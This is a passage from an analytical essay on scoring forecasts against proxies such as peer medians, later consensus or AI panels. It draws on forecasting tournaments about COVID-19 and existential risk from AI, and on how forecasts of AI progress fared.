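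Some of this agreement was almost inevitable. One combination was a mask mandate, free masks and a stay-at-home order, which nearly anyone would expect to save more lives than any one of those policies alone. The forecasters also drew on published models and news stories that both teams could read, so the two teams' evidence was not separate.

The forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked, were much too low. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, but about 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the forecasters gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, a total the country had already passed by the end of September. Two closely related outcomes aren't enough to show that reciprocal scoring caused these errors, especially since the study had no team working for ordinary accuracy rewards. Karger and colleagues also note that other projections for 2020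 were similar. But no one could have told from the teams' agreement that both were wrong.

The policy rankings are harder to judge. Karger and colleagues found that later research broadly supported the forecasters' low ranking of contact tracing and of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. The forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order highest of any single policy. Several studies found only weak evidence for such orders, but the order in the question was stricter than most that American states adopted.

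After the tournament, 7 of the 19 people who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the difference at about 15% on average. Seven respondents gave the reason that their own team's median, even if inaccurate, was a good guide to the other team's. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked. The herding model predicts these motives, and they appeared even among experienced forecasters with a reputation for accuracy.

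### Hidden forecasts, larger teams and anonymity

An organiser can stop people from copying the group's forecast by hiding it. The COVID-19 tournament did this for its first four days, then opened the message boards and showed each team its own median. If it had hidden forecasts throughout, people couldn't have used their team's median to predict the other team's, but they would also have learned less from their teammates. Even when forecasts are hidden, people can still guess what others will conclude from a projection that everyone has read.

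Karger and colleagues recommend handling private information with large teams that share what they find. Suppose a forecaster has read an article in an obscure language and thinks that each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she has good reason to use it. If each person's chance is only 1%, the chance that they all miss it is about 60%. A person who finds the article must also convince much of the team to move the median, and the discussion that spreads useful facts can also spread mistakes.

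Paying for agreement also invites collusion, since two friends on opposite teams could settle on their numbers in advance. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret, monitoring people's reasoning, and using more than two teams. These measures would make private deals harder, but people can sometimes coordinate without one. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a simple game that paid them according to each other's reports. They soon settled on false reports that paid more than the truth, and were less honest than people paid a fixed amount. Coordination was unusually easy in this experiment because participants could see the possible earnings and played many rounds. Honest reporting also took no effort, which favoured the fixed payment. A forecasting tournament with many similar questions could give people some of the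 same opportunities to learn to coordinate.

The Bayesian truth serum is another way to reward answers that nobody can check. People give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be, and the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted. A minority view can therefore earn more than the majority view. But the method needs a large group with a shared starting belief, and it too has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty.

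### Scoring people against a later forecaster

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, choose the proxy more carefully and let each forecaster see all earlier reports. Participants arrive one at a time and give their probability once. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The final forecast then serves as the proxy for participants who reported well before it.

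Each of them earns a reward for improving on the previous forecast. If g is the previous forecast, f is the new one and q is the final one, the reward is

q ln(f/g) + (1 − q) ln((1 − f)/(1 − g)).

This is a logarithmic reward, so higher is better. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, which makes lazy agreement less attractive than in the example with Anna, Bob and Charlie.

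A forecaster paid to match the final forecast can have reason to report honestly. The final participant can infer the earlier forecaster's evidence from her report, and has also seen the evidence of everyone who came later. A rational person can't predict in which direction new evidence will move her belief, because if she could, she would already have changed it. The earlier forecaster therefore expects the final forecast to equal her own present belief on average, which makes it an unbiased proxy from her point of view.

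Participants near the end could exaggerate their evidence and distort the final forecast, so Srinivasan and colleagues pay the last few a flat fee. For everyone else, they prove that each additional independent piece of evidence reduces the maximum influence of a false report by at least a fixed proportion. With enough participants between each scored participant and the final forecast, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and each scored participant strictly prefers it if the others are honest.

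The proof assumes that everyone is rational and indifferent to risk, starts from the same prior belief, and knows this about everyone else. It also assumes that each possible piece of private evidence leads to a different forecast, so that others can infer the evidence from the report, and that everyone's evidence is somewhat informative but never decisive. People's evidence must also be independent given the outcome. This assumption seems the least realistic for long-range questions. If ten participants all relied on the same flawed study, a later one may count it ten times and become much too confident. An early participant who foresees this will do better by leaning toward the study's conclusion than by reporting her doubts.

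Experiments on simpler markets of this kind have had mixed results. In an experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), which Lehmann reviews, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn. A market that paid according to its own closing price was as accurate as one that paid according to the truth, but many participants failed a comprehension check and may not have understood the difference. In a smaller experiment by Slamka and colleagues (2012), three self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

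Two newer experiments give somewhat better evidence that peer-based rewards can increase effort and accuracy. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found proxy scoring about as effective as Brier scoring for improving forecasts of unlikely events. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) asked people which of two boxes was the correct one and let them do extra work to see marbles drawn from it. People who bet on the truth did the most extra work, followed by people who bet on other participants' answers and then people without incentives, and the extra work improved accuracy. The researchers fully explained the payments without hinting that honesty was the best strategy, so this is a cleaner test of the incentive than most. However, betting on other people's answers made participants in a second study less confident that they understood the task, and a very similar mechanism had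 no effect on honesty in a separate 2025 experiment.

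## Using proxy scores on long-range questions about AI

An organiser can't use outcomes to choose or reward people who forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Most of the forecasters will be dead by then, and governments have to decide much sooner how seriously to take the risk. The organiser can score the same people on questions that close within a year or two, but nobody knows how far skill on those questions carries over to forecasts about the end of the century. The organiser can at least compute a proxy score for the 2100 question itself.

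### The proposal of 2022

Tetlock and colleagues proposed that tournaments on existential risk should score forecasters against outcomes where possible, which they call the gold standard, and add intersubjective measures, the silver standard, where it isn't. In a method they call shadowing, forecasters also predict another team's median answer to any question that will take years to resolve, and the organiser can score that prediction within days. Forecasters get feedback quickly enough to learn from it, though they learn about other forecasters rather than the outcome.

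They expected the accuracy of these shadow forecasts to fall more slowly than that of ordinary forecasts as the time horizon lengthened. People who won't be checked for twenty years may feel less accountable, and Tetlock's earlier work suggested that delayed feedback leads people to make stronger forecasts based on a favourite theory. Both arguments concern how careful and restrained forecasters are, not the errors that a hardworking panel might share. The proposal acknowledges that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

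A panel's opinions can also help an organiser decide which short-run questions to ask. Panel members forecast a distant event twice, once assuming that some earlier event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Tetlock and colleagues define the evidence ratio as the gap between the two mean forecasts divided by the average spread of opinion within each case. In their example, a panel puts the chance of annual world growth above 15% by 2045 at 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and at 10% if it doesn't. If opinions in each case typically vary by 10 points, the ratio is 3.5. The growth forecast is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series, so the ratio for that question is 0. A high ratio shows only that the panel thinks a question is informative, so a panel that is wrong about how AI would lead to a catastrophe will also choose the wrong warning signs.

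### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried part of this plan in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast nuclear, biological, AI and other risks, first alone and then in teams. According to Hadshar, writing with the institute, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. More accurate metapredictions earned higher scores.

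Asking participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts reduces the pressure to herd. A participant who believed 20% could report 20% and predict that superforecasters would say 0.5% without hurting her score. But her score then depended on how well she could predict other participants' forecasts, so she could score well even if her own forecast was careless.

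The table gives median forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts with the best reciprocal scores (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

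The experts' median forecast for 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

In both groups, people who were better at predicting the others' views gave lower estimates of the risk. Perhaps people who understand a debate well enough to predict both sides also judge it better. Hadshar mentions evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with short-range accuracy, but nobody has shown that they correlate with long-range accuracy. The superforecasters' higher scores may also just reflect their familiarity with one another. They predicted the experts' views no better than the experts did, and their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters,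 a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

The reference group matters even more when the score applies to people's own forecasts. If one forecaster says 3% and another says 0.38%, using the superforecasters' median as the proxy gives the first a penalty of 0.0007 and the second none. Using the experts' median instead reverses the penalties.

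These penalties are also small. A forecast 10 percentage points from the proxy on an ordinary question receives a penalty of 0.01, about fifteen times the penalty for an eightfold disagreement about human extinction. The extinction forecasts would barely affect anyone's rank in an average over many questions. An organiser who cares about them would have to score them separately or use a rule that is more sensitive to small probabilities.

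Recruitment shapes the panels too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement long concerned about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures come from a passage of the tournament report that a reader quotes below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Another reader points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. In a later study by the institute, 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI formed two camps, either of which could serve as a panel of well-informed people. The concerned camp put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

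The wording of a question can also affect proxy scores. When the institute surveyed the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower if people answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were used to probabilities or already had a view.

### How the consensus on AI has done

Some of the tournament's short-run questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises a 2025 report on 38 of the 172. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. The median of all participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports using a median as a proxy. However, the median didn't clearly beat a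 simple extrapolation of past trends.

AI was one of the areas where both groups did badly. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
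| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Suppose that in 2022 one forecaster gave the Olympiad gold a 50% chance and another copied the superforecasters' median, which was also the proxy.

| Forecast | Penalty before resolution | Penalty after resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.228 | 0.250 |
| 2.3%, copied from the median | 0 | 0.955 |

The copier would have had a perfect score for three years. Using the experts' median as the proxy would have been no better, since the copier would still have been far ahead (0.004 against 0.171).

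One surprise doesn't prove that the first forecaster had the better probability in 2022. On average, 50% scores better than 2.3% only if the true probability was above 26%, halfway between them, and an event less likely than that can still happen. All four results together are harder to explain by luck. If they were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000. They weren't independent, because general progress in language models raised the chance of each. But however closely the results were linked, the chance of all four would be no higher than 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities.

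Most later forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what happened, and concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, and the best score had reached 94% by September. A proxy score would have penalised Todd's forecast for being higher than most people's, even though the lower forecasts were less accurate.

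The largest miss was on open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026. The long horizon doesn't entirely explain this miss. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

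This may be weaker evidence than it seems. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, and that many of his forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the old one. If other forecasters reasoned the same way, a single misjudgment about the pace of AI would have caused errors in their forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and mathematics. Counting each error as a separate failure would then exaggerate how unreliable the forecasters are. Alexander notes that some experts don't think AI forecasting has a special problem.

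Early scoring can also exaggerate the failures. By September, a model may already have passed the score people expected by December, which shows that their forecasts were too low, but forecasts that were too high can't be identified until December. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examines a similar effect in 2,018 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. When the data were collected, 35 of them (1.7%) had an outcome before their scheduled resolution date, and including these visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasts looked. Some of Todd's comparisons have this problem, as does the 5% forecast for mathematics, although an event that happens in September can't be undone by December.

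Outside AI, crowds have a better record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, in which events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied. Forecasters have also been too optimistic about some technologies. The tournament's participants expected much more progress in carbon capture and green hydrogen than occurred. On AI, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

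The misses don't make the consensus useless, but good calibration over a million questions doesn't rule out bias on particular topics. The same analysis found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A crowd whose forecasts are too low on AI and too high on green hydrogen can look well calibrated overall, but a proxy score on AI questions would still penalise people for expecting faster progress than the crowd does.

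It is less clear how much this matters for extinction forecasts. The superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament had given a median tournament forecast of 0.225% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. In the survey, their median was 1% if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. If they underestimated how soon it will arrive, their overall figure is probably too low by their own reasoning. But rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't show whether 1% is the right figure once such systems exist.

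The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions that had resolved and their beliefs about long-term risks. This is some evidence against the idea that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates because they were better forecasters, though a modest link could easily go undetected with so few people and questions. The participants most worried about AI and those least worried also largely agreed about 45 shorter-run indicators, so those outcomes may never provide much evidence about which side is right.

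### Scoring against a later consensus

Tetlock and colleagues wanted to test how well intersubjective forecasts made in 2022 anticipated ordinary forecasts made in 2023 or 2024. An organiser could turn this test into a scoring rule by paying 2022 forecasters according to how close they came to the consensus in, say, 2027. The forecasters couldn't copy that consensus because it wouldn't exist yet, and the later panel would have seen five more years of evidence. In the Olympiad example, the forecaster who said 50% would have overtaken the copier as soon as the consensus rose above 26%, even if that happened well before the gold medal.

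The benefit depends on how quickly the consensus improves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) provides a rough measure from 179 long-running Metaculus questions. Between the start of November 2022 and the start of February 2023, the crowd moved about 6% of the remaining distance toward the eventual outcome, after allowing for the influence of language models' forecasts. Part of the remaining distance was due to luck that no crowd could have foreseen, but the crowd clearly improved little in those three months.

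A slow-moving consensus also gives forecasters an incentive to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes 50%, the consensus is at 2.3%, and she expects it to cover 6% of the distance to her own view before the scoring date. Her best report is then about 5%. If she expects it to cover half the distance, her best report is 26%. Scoring later brings her best report closer to her belief but gives up the quick feedback that was the reason for using a proxy.

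Extinction poses a further problem, since a later panel can only meet if people are still alive. Consider someone who shares both of the experts' medians, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, and whom a panel will score in 2050. If humanity survives until then, the chance she gives to extinction in the following fifty years is

(0.03 − 0.011) / (1 − 0.011) = 0.019.

She will be paid only if 1.9% is the relevant probability, so her best report today is 1.9%, even with a perfectly rational panel. The rule gives her a reason to leave out the risk before 2050, which is probably what policymakers most need to hear about. A shorter wait reduces this error.

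### AI forecasters as the panel

A panel of AI systems would avoid some of the practical difficulties. Alexander estimates that a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, whereas AI systems can answer a long list of questions at once. They are also now about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench too.

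A larger AI panel isn't necessarily better. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, presumably in part because some of the bots were weak. AI systems also tend to make similar errors, which limits how much averaging can improve any AI panel's forecasts.

Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and calls the three models "a single oracle with noise". The 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' mistakes are, because the errors also include luck that all forecasters share. Two forecasters who both say 70% are both off by 70 points if the event doesn't happen, even if 70% was exactly right. The human crowd's penalty on these questions was 0.084, which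 is a rough upper limit on the penalty due to luck, and the models' penalties were between 0.16 and 0.18. Removing that much shared luck would still leave a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes.

If n forecasters have equally large errors and each pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With ρ = 0.5, averaging three models reduces the variance by a third, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. With ρ = 0.2, averaging ten forecasters would reduce it by 72%. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the models share, and all three of Spiro's models overestimated the probability of events on average.

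Those models are now old, but newer ones also resemble one another. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts. Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained specially for forecasting differed more. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but removing it from the best five-forecast team lowered the team's score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the order of these effects matters more than their exact sizes. Accurate forecasters also agree with one another, so similar forecasts don't always mean similar mistakes.

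*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that mistakes are more alike among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel could therefore make it less varied. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) offers a possible remedy, a method that learns how much weight to give each model. Across 15 models, the learned weights were higher for those with unusual errors (a correlation of 0.48) and almost unrelated to individual accuracy. An organiser could weight a panel in the same way, but would have to learn the weights from questions that have already resolved.

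Forecasters may also have access to the panel. If the organiser uses public models, a forecaster can ask them the same question and submit their average answer instead of her own belief. Keeping the models and prompts secret would help only a little if most leading models give nearly the same answer.

An AI panel might not be an independent check on the human consensus either. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT appeared closely resembled the models' biases across five subject areas. This suggests that the models learned them from human writing, though five data points are too few to establish it. But AI and human forecasters both gave the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem, so a panel of either would have given a nearly perfect score to anyone who repeated it.
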